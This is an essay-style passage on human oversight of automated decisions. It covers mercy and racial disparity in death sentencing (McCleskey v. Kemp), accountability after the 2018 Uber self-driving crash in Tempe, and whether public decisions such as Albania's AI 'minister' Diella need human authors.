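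In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), Martha Nussbaum rejects the sharp division between justice and mercy, arguing that both grow out of close attention to a particular life. A judge who follows an offender's story as a reader follows a novel will usually find obstacles that made it harder to act well, and may then punish less while still holding the person at fault. This describes well how jurors can come to feel mercy, but it doesn't fully resolve Murphy's dilemma, because if the obstacles make the offender less blameworthy, the lighter sentence is just rather than merciful. The approach also risks condescension. *Compassion*, a chapter on the philosophical debate, reports Justice Thomas's complaint that appeals to a defendant's disadvantaged background give people too little credit for their own choices.

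Another reply to Murphy is that desert sets only a maximum punishment. If death is the most a murderer deserves, the state may execute him but has no duty to, and a jury that chooses prison wrongs no one. The difficulty is that another jury may sentence a different murderer to death. His sentence, taken alone, is just because it is no more than he deserves, but he has been treated unfairly if juries spare others for bad reasons.

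### Whom Georgia spared

In 1978, Warren McCleskey, a Black man, took part in an armed robbery of an Atlanta furniture store during which a white police officer was shot dead. Under Georgia's new law, a jury had to find at least one listed aggravating circumstance before it could choose between death and life in prison. McCleskey's jury found two, the robbery and the killing of an officer. His lawyers offered no mitigating evidence, and the jury chose death.

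McCleskey argued that race had influenced who received that sentence. His evidence came from David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had studied more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The Supreme Court's opinion in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which FindLaw reproduces, gives their main figures:

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received death |
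|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Looking only at the defendant's race would have hidden this pattern. Overall, 7% of white defendants and 4% of Black defendants received death sentences. Black defendants had the lower rate because most of them had Black victims, and Georgia seldom executed anyone for killing a Black person.

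The researchers collected data on 230 factors that could have explained the gap. In a model that accounted for 39 of them, people charged with killing a white victim were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing a Black victim. The defendant's race made little difference, a factor of 1.1.

Baldus and his colleagues also sorted the cases by how serious they were. The effect of race disappeared in the worst cases, where almost anyone would have chosen death, and was strongest in the middle, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In that middle group, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of cases with Black victims, so people who had killed a Black person were spared more often. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in this group.

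The trial judge distrusted this evidence because some of the data were missing and because adding 20 more factors to the largest model made the effect of race much less statistically significant. That model accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in sentences. The judge misread this statistic as a count of wrong predictions and complained that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases.

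The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Justice Powell wrote that the figures showed at most a risk that race had affected some decisions, and that McCleskey had to prove that someone had deliberately discriminated against him. Hundreds of juries had produced the pattern, each weighing countless facts about one person. Powell quoted a warning that "the power to be lenient [also] is the power to discriminate", but thought that a system without leniency would be alien to American justice.

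Powell was right that a pattern across cases can't show what happened in one jury room. But jurors don't have to give reasons for granting or refusing mercy, so a defendant can hardly ever prove why they refused it. Comparing many cases may be the only way to detect discrimination, and the ruling made such comparisons nearly useless to the person facing execution. The disparity seems to have grown after sentencing. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the same Georgia cases to their final outcomes and found that killers of white victims were 17 times as likely to be executed.

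### Blackmun and Scalia

Justice Blackmun had voted to uphold the death penalty in both *Furman* and *Woodson*, but he changed his mind shortly before he retired. When the Court declined in February 1994 to hear *Callins v. Collins*, the appeal of a Texas man who had shot someone in a tavern, Blackmun wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death" (U.S. Supreme Court, 1994).

Blackmun argued that no state could meet both of the Court's demands: "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness." *Furman* required consistency, so states had to limit juries' discretion. *Woodson* and the cases that followed it required fairness to the individual, so juries had to be free to consider anything that might persuade them to spare a defendant.

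The limits that made Texas's death penalty law consistent also made it unfair to Johnny Penry. To satisfy *Furman*, Texas had juries answer three set questions, and three unanimous answers of yes meant death. Penry's jury heard that he had an intellectual disability and had been abused as a child, but none of the questions let the jury give full weight to either fact. The Court overturned his sentence in 1989.

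One compromise is to use strict rules to decide who is eligible for the death penalty and then let juries spare anyone in that group. Georgia did roughly this. Blackmun answered that this compromise only reduces the number of people exposed to arbitrary treatment, and that the Georgia study had found racial bias in how those people were sentenced. He concluded that the death penalty was unconstitutional.

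Justice Scalia agreed that the two demands were incompatible but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the Constitution plainly allows the death penalty, because the Fifth Amendment mentions capital crimes and forbids the government to take a life "without due process of law". If two rules that judges had invented made the death penalty impossible to carry out, at least one had to be wrong. Scalia also contrasted Blackmun's detailed description of Callins's coming execution with the killing of the man in the tavern, who had bled to death on the floor with no chance to prepare.

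The conflict both justices identified comes from the nature of mercy, although their disagreement over what to give up was about American constitutional law. A jury that may be lenient for reasons nobody could list in advance will treat some similar people differently. Blackmun thought this intolerable in capital cases because they create a heightened need for both consistency and individual fairness. Where the punishment is a fine or a year in prison, a society might reasonably accept some unevenness to allow for mercy, though not unevenness that follows the victim's race.

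### Judges who could be defendants

A machine might distribute leniency more evenly than Georgia's juries did. An auditor could change the victim's race in a thousand case files and check that the machine spared the same people. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) would still object. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that the power to judge should belong to people who could one day be judged themselves. A juror can imagine having been the defendant, with worse luck. The verdict is then an act of self-government, in which citizens apply to one another rules that bind them all. A machine can't take part in this relationship because it can't go to prison.

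Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), connects this idea to mercy. They argue that being able to trade places helps people to be merciful, and that mercy is impossible in principle to automate, even if machines become better judges by every measure of results. Brennan-Marquez repeated part of the argument in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez said that legal rules cannot fully explain mercy, because mercy is by definition undeserved, and that this makes it far harder to automate than justice.

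That would rule out a program made of fixed rules. If a program halved the sentence of everyone who apologised, the reduction would become an entitlement, and defendants would learn to apologise. But a current language model doesn't need a rule for every case. It could be given a defendant's statement and recommend a lighter sentence without implying that the law was wrong. So the argument has to rest on who shows mercy, not on whether anyone can write mercy down as a rule.

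The argument fits jurors best, because they come from the public, decide one case and go home to live under the same law. It fits professional judges less well. A judge can in theory face a murder charge, but a prosperous judge of 60 is unlikely to end up as the drunk lookout at a robbery. The argument doesn't fit an immigration judge who is a citizen at all, since that judge can order a foreigner's deportation but will never face it. It would disqualify that judge along with the machine. The argument therefore supports juries, and some judges in some cases, but not human decision-makers in general.

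The chance of trading places does not guarantee mercy either. Every juror in Georgia could have become a defendant, but that did not prevent the pattern Baldus found. A juror can also imagine being the victim, and may find that easier when the victim resembles them. And people can show mercy even to someone whose place they could never take. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez count Seneca among their philosophical forerunners, but Seneca addressed his essay on mercy to the emperor Nero, whom no court could try.

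Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a different objection, that trading places matters because of what it achieves, and AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. One benefit may be that people hesitate to impose burdens they might have to bear themselves. This restrains a human judge who would otherwise be careless or selfish, but a machine with no interests may not need the same restraint. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that self-government is valuable in itself. The case for human judges would then depend less on mercy than on who may decide in the public's name.

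### A test for mercy

An overseer can provide mercy if they hear the person affected and may be lenient without showing that the rule was mistaken. Nobody in Woodson's trial could be lenient in this way. Georgia's juries could both hear the defendant and be lenient, since the law gave them a separate hearing on the sentence and let them choose life for any reason. They still spared people unequally, so a court that wants mercy also has to watch for discrimination across cases.

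The person who shows mercy need not take part in every decision. A sentence could be automatic and a governor could commute it later, which would make the governor a switch and not a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. But a governor who only reads a summary of the file hasn't heard the prisoner. One who intervenes only when the courts have made a mistake, which is how White expected clemency to work, is correcting errors rather than showing mercy. An official using the Dutch hardship clause would not be showing mercy in this sense either, because the clause allows the official to depart from the rule only when there is undue harm.

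A low error rate doesn't show whether a defendant should receive mercy. North Carolina's law required a death sentence for everyone convicted of first-degree murder, so a program that imposed the sentences would have condemned Woodson and made no errors by the law's own standard.

A defendant's later conduct doesn't determine whether sparing him was merciful either. Woodson left prison on parole in 1993. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life* reports that he had committed no crimes since, managed the kitchen of a homeless mission in Raleigh, and preached to prisoners. This shows he could live safely outside prison. But if he had robbed another store in 1994, a juror who had listened to him 20 years earlier and voted to let him live would still have shown him mercy.

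## The Tempe self-driving crash: someone to hold responsible

An overseer may be there so that somebody has to answer if an automated process goes wrong, whereas jurors don't have to answer for refusing mercy. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

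The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
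| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
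| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second, without alerting the driver, before any emergency braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its braking limits. By then it could not avoid hitting Herzberg, so it did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and it hit her at 39 mph.

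The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

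In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as they become rarer. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

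The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### One conviction

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had run a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that she recommended further police investigation of Vasquez.

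Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The crime carries a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

### Four meanings of accountability

When people ask for accountability after a death like this, they may want any of four things:

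- an explanation of what happened and why
- moral blame for whoever acted wrongly
- legal liability, meaning punishment or compensation
- an incentive for the people who could prevent the next crash

The explanation of the crash came from the car's data, the videos and the phone records, and Vasquez contributed little to it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't touched it. The NTSB also separates explanation from liability. It does not assign fault, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

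People did have someone to blame in Vasquez, and with good reason, since she knew that Uber banned phone use at the wheel. Legal liability was split, with Vasquez receiving the criminal sentence and Uber paying the settlement.

Her conviction gave Uber little incentive to change. It might persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, although Uber already dismissed some drivers for using them. But no safety driver could redesign the braking rule or bring back the second operator. Uber did both before it resumed testing in December 2018, nearly five years before her plea. It also installed cameras that raise an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor had ordered Uber to stop testing there, which probably did more to persuade the company to change than the later court case against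 Vasquez.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a technology's reputation in a similar way. When a complex system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar role, the "liability sponge", but Elish focuses more on how news coverage and system design steer blame towards the operator, whether or not anyone intended it.

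Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were sending water to the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

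Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered when one had. The press blamed the computer, partly, Elish thinks, because the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a well-publicised accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, news outlets were showing video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault.

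Waiting for an investigation isn't always enough, though. Prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months after the NTSB had published a detailed list of Uber's failures.

Vasquez fits the idea less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road and stop the car, and she chose to watch television. Her conviction for endangerment may therefore be fair. But it would be unfair to also blame her for the braking rule, the missing second operator and the unwatched videos, which she could not control.

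### When nobody seems responsible

Moral crumple zones put too much blame on one person. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, arguing that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, so it may be unfair to blame any of them.

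Suppose a self-driving car has learned from millions of miles of traffic to speed up slightly when a lorry follows too closely. Nobody programmed this, and it never appeared in testing. The car then speeds up into a cyclist and kills him while its owner is asleep in the back, as the law allows. The engineers followed every safety standard, so it is hard to name anybody who did wrong.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that such cases leave a real gap in responsibility. People have many ways to hold one another responsible besides blaming whoever had direct control. The company can owe the family an explanation, compensation and a repair to the software, even if no engineer was careless. If somebody was careless in releasing an unpredictable machine, that person is to blame for the release. If nobody was, the death was an accident without a culprit, and such accidents long predate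 computers.

A related view is that an organisation can be responsible when no individual is. Each employee may know too little to foresee a crash, but the company can combine what its engineers, testers and drivers know and change its procedures, so we can criticise it for failing to do so. But a company can't feel guilt or go to prison, so people who want somebody to suffer for a death may find this unsatisfying.

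John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, the doctor who chooses may feel guilty for years despite doing nothing wrong. Handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt. This is plausible for real dilemmas, but accepting the argument would also give organisations a reason to describe avoidable harm as tragic.

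The Tempe crash was not a tragic choice, because braking would not have put anyone in comparable danger. Nor was there much of a responsibility gap. The software's trouble in classifying Herzberg may have been hard to predict in detail, but people had decided that it would discard her earlier positions and wait a second before braking. Uber's driver training covered jaywalking pedestrians, so the company knew that its cars would meet them. Many people contributed to the death, and convicting one of them could not account for the responsibility of the rest.

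### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aim to prevent responsibility gaps through system design. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Their example of a tracking failure is a program that was meant to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

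The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The responsible person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

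Uber's car failed the tracking condition. The relevant moral reason was that a person was in the road, and it applied wherever she chose to cross. The software's ability to recognise her as a pedestrian depended partly on whether there was a crosswalk, much as the other program depended on snow. The car did respond to one human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking, but gave it priority when a life was at stake. Vasquez was supposed to make up for these limits, but she wasn't watching, so the car and driver together also failed to respond to the person in the road.

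Several people probably met the tracing condition. Vasquez had learned about the software's limitations in training and could understand that people would blame her if she ignored the road. Her responsibility traces back to when she set up her phone, about 15 minutes before the drive. The engineers who wrote the braking rule could understand what would happen if the driver did not react during that second. The managers who removed the second operator could understand that they were relying on one person's attention.

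A system can therefore be out of control while people are still responsible for it. Tracing identifies people who may be to blame, but not how much blame each of them deserves, and a company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by appointing one well-trained person to take the blame for everything.

### A test for accountability

An overseer can fairly take the blame for a failure only if they had the information, time, power and training to prevent it. Vasquez had all four for her failure to watch the road:

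- Information: streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg.
- Time: she would have had at least two seconds if she had been looking.
- Power: braking or steering would have given her control immediately.
- Training: she had completed a three-week course, which included practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case from an Arizona law journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Vasquez didn't need to respond instantly, because she could have seen Herzberg well before the alert. But Uber required its drivers to record events on the tablet. A driver who had looked away to do so, relying on the car for a warning, would have received it a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

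It is also unclear what "could have" means. The NTSB says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so few people may be able to watch a reliable machine well for hours. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, although it seldom checked, which gave it good reason to expect more inattention. Vasquez still deserves blame for deliberately streaming a show. A driver whose mind wandered after two hours of uneventful driving would deserve much less, and the employer who designed the job would deserve more.

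The test has to be applied to each failure separately. Uber's managers had months, not seconds, to check the videos or restore the second operator. They had the information and the authority. They may have lacked the training, since the person in charge of safety had no background in it, but the company could have corrected that too.

### Paying without blame

A liability rule can work without any of this. The law could make the company pay for every death its cars cause, however careful it had been. Such a rule needs only an identifiable party with enough money to pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this kind of strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

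The rule would compensate the family quickly, and it could also make the company more careful. Suppose a second operator in every car costs $4 million a year and prevents one death every two years. If the company must pay $10 million for each death, the second operators save it an average of $5 million a year, which is more than they cost. If the driver is liable instead and can't pay, the company saves $4 million a year by removing the second operators. Liability creates the right incentive only if it falls on someone who can reduce the risk.

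Assigning liability is therefore a poor justification, on its own, for putting a human in the loop. A company can pay damages without a safety driver, who usually couldn't afford them anyway. Holding an individual responsible adds something only if that person could have prevented the harm. The same test applies to a doctor who signs an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Personal liability can even do harm if overseers start following the machine because that is easier to defend than overruling it.

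### Placing responsibility higher up

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on. If the car prompts that person to take over, it must allow them enough time, and they lose this immunity if they fail to take over. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

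Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver, the manufacturer or the programmer was responsible.

These laws would not have protected Vasquez, because her car was a prototype that needed constant watching. But under the 2024 Act, a company can't get a car authorised as self-driving and still depend on the person inside to catch its mistakes at a moment's notice. The law also includes part of the accountability test, because it allows time for a handover.

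*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. A bank's systems may make thousands of decisions a minute, so a person who approved each one would have no time to understand any of them.

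Britain already has a way to assign such accountability in banking. Each senior manager must have a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area, so they have to consider what the manager could have done. If Arizona had applied a similar rule to self-driving tests, a named executive at Uber would have had to explain why only one person was watching the road and why the videos went unwatched.

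Senior managers can also become crumple zones if they take responsibility for systems they don't understand or have no authority to stop. Even a well-informed executive who answers for a million loan decisions can't say much about any one of them. Holding that executive responsible may bring compensation and better software to a customer who was refused a loan, but the customer will still need someone else to explain the refusal.

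## Albania's AI minister: whether public decisions need human authors

Software at British banks holds no office, and senior managers answer for what it decides. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join his cabinet. CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that he described Diella as a member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually". Diella was to oversee all public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", because nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella.

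Diella was already a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

### A minister without powers

The president's decree of 12 September 2025, which appointed Rama prime minister, also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later the president approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out. Rama still gave Diella the floor in parliament that week. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he justified this by saying the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. A video of the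 avatar then played, including the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", and opposition members walked out.

The opposition wanted to know who would be responsible for the program. According to Channels TV, opposition member Berisha asked, "Who will control Diella?" Thirty-nine lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility that no law provided for.

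On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its announcement, which gives three grounds. The decrees affected only Rama and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as legislation. The lawmakers were not a party to any conflict between state bodies. The court could not check a minister's eligibility, because there was no actual minister. The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

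The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a program without legal capacity, used as a tool for processing procurement data. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions. Rama kept his decrees because Diella is not a minister, and the power to award contracts stays with the officials who already had it.

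Diella does not appear to have awarded any contracts. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it made decisions, and an IT specialist told the broadcaster it was "just a chatbot". An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In November 2026, presenting a new system of centralised purchasing, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the software and that Diella was being prepared for it.

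The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes how Diella would collect a firm's details from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to gather documents. Rama also said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary, people will still make the decisions. However, Albania's public broadcaster still calls Diella a minister, as in Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

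In practice, people answer for Diella. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government, saying officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging.

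### Two identical contracts

Albania has not yet let a machine make a public decision, but Rama's announcement raises the question of what would be missing if it did. Suppose a town receives two bids for a new school roof. Its rules give the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the other proportionally fewer, and an evaluator scores the quality of each design out of 100.

| | Company A | Company B |
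|---|---|---|
| Price | €1 million | €1.25 million |
| Points for price | 100 | 80 |
| Points for quality | 60 | 90 |
| Total if price and quality count equally | 80 | 85 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 88 | 83 |

The town council has decided that price and quality count equally. In one version, an official studies the designs, marks them and awards the contract to Company B. In the other, an AI system gives the same marks, writes the same explanation and sends the same contract. In both versions, Company A can appeal and the mayor answers for the result.

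Anyone who still thinks the second town has lost something is concerned with authorship, the idea that people acting for the citizens should make the citizens' collective decisions. The loss is clearer with elections. If a program could predict every vote perfectly, a country could skip the election and get the same parliament. But the citizens would not have chosen that parliament, because predicting their decision correctly is different from letting them make it.

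This applies less obviously to a contract for a school roof. Most residents never chose the official who awards it, and few will ever hear about the bids. Defenders of authorship therefore have to explain how an official's decision becomes the town's decision, and why an automated system's decision can't.

### Acting in the public's name

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the Israeli law professors Dorfman and Harel argue that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions, meaning decisions made in the name of the public. They hold that the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good the decisions are. They also argue that extensive use of AI in public institutions distances citizens from decisions and so undermines citizens' authorship of them.

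The idea comes from a debate about privatisation. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that would have let a company run a prison. The judges objected to a private business exercising the state's power over prisoners at all, regardless of whether it would treat them worse than the state did.

On this line of argument, a company lacks the ability to defer to the public's point of view. An official in the roof case might privately think that the town should buy the cheapest roof and spend the rest on a library. But the council has decided that quality matters as much as price, so the official sets that preference aside and decides from the town's point of view, which makes the official's act the town's act. A consultant who recommends Company B because it has the better engineers may reach the same answer, but is giving a personal opinion.

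On this argument, an algorithm does not defer to the public even when its output matches what the public wants, because it has no opinion of its own to put aside. It also holds no office and takes no part in the continuing exchange in which officials learn from politicians and citizens what the public wants and adjust what they do.

Dorfman and Harel also give three more concrete conditions for a public decision: transparency, the possibility of participation, and the possibility of challenge. They say that AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons, not because of a passing technical weakness. Diella would have failed on transparency in 2025, since the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. But a government could publish all of that, consult citizens about the scoring rules and let losing bidders appeal. None of the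 three conditions requires a human decision-maker, so if meeting them were enough, a well-run system could make public decisions. The claim that the failure is structural therefore has to rest on deference.

Current language models make that claim harder to defend. If the council tells a model to give durability as much weight as price, the model can follow the instruction even where it would otherwise recommend the cheaper roof, and it can change its recommendation when the council changes its mind. This looks much like deference. A critic can reply that the model only behaves as if it deferred, but citizens usually can't observe what an official is thinking either. The better reply is that the official has accepted the duties of an office that the citizens' institutions created and can take away. The argument then depends more on office than on any human ability, and office alone isn't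 enough, because a corrupt official who takes €50,000 to choose Company B is deferring to that company.

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, looks at administrations instead of single officials. Frost describes them as communities of practice, in which officials argue with one another and with elected representatives and rely on unwritten practical knowledge. An official may remember that Company B left another school without a roof one winter, mention it to a colleague, and then ask a councillor whether the town would accept the risk. Through many such conversations, an administration can keep track of what a divided public wants. Frost thinks machine learning models do not fit into this process, and would not even if they became unbiased and easy to explain.

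The argument about unwritten knowledge is weaker now that a language model can join a discussion and ask officials what they remember. But replacing 50 officials with one system also removes 50 people who might object to a bad policy, as some Dutch case managers did over childcare benefits.

### Reasons the public can see

A separate objection to machine learning concerns what citizens can know about public decisions. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people have an interest not only in being treated as equals but also in being able to see that they are. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes and favour themselves without noticing, so citizens who can't see how an institution treats them have little reason to trust that it treats them equally.

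Christiano writes mainly about parliaments. Extended to officials and courts, his view implies that a decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the ends the lawmaker chose, it rests on reasons that connect those ends to the case, and the public can see those reasons. This requires more than the explanation owed to someone like Eric Loomis, because taxpayers who never bid for the roof also have an interest in seeing why the town paid €250,000 more.

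Machine learning can break this connection in two ways. First, a system that learns from thousands of old contracts to predict which firms will finish on time might mark Company A down because firms of its size and age were often late. That evidence is about similar firms and doesn't identify anything in Company A's plan that conflicts with what the council wanted. Second, the method may be too complex for anyone to trace or, like that of COMPAS, a trade secret.

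This objection can be met without a human decision-maker. A simple program that applies a published formula gives citizens reasons they can check, while an official who writes "B is better" does not. So the roof contract awarded by machine could meet the objection and still lack a human author. The objection is also weaker if bribes have been deciding contracts, because the officials' stated reasons were never the real ones and replacing the officials removes fewer genuine reasons than it would in an honest administration. The new system would still need people who can explain its awards and an authority that can review them.

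### Parliament as the author

One reply to Dorfman and Harel is that citizens remain the authors of automated decisions if their parliament adopts the system that makes them. Parliament already passes a law and leaves others to award roof contracts, so it could just as well leave that to software.

Governments already make many decisions this way, by formula. A program works out most people's income tax, and hardly anyone thinks the bill would be more truly the public's decision if a clerk had done the multiplication. In the roof case, the council's choice of weights determined the winner. If price had counted for 70%, Company A would have won with the same bids and marks. Setting the weights may therefore be a better claim to authorship of the decision than adding up the points.

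But the weights did not settle everything. If the evaluator had given Company A's design 75 points for quality instead of 60, A would have won by 87.5 to 85. The council never said whether a roof that lasts ten years longer is worth closing the school for an extra month. A system that decides this is choosing between the town's aims, and the council can't be the author of a choice it never considered. A parliament that enacted "the best bid is whichever one the system prefers" would have authorised the system, but it would not be the author of each award, just as a people who elected a king would not be the author of his wars.

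The reply also depends on parliament having adopted the system. Albania's president issued the decrees, and according to the Constitutional Court they created no new powers. The decrees made Rama answerable for Diella, but answering for a system is different from deciding who should build a particular road.

### Freedom from officials

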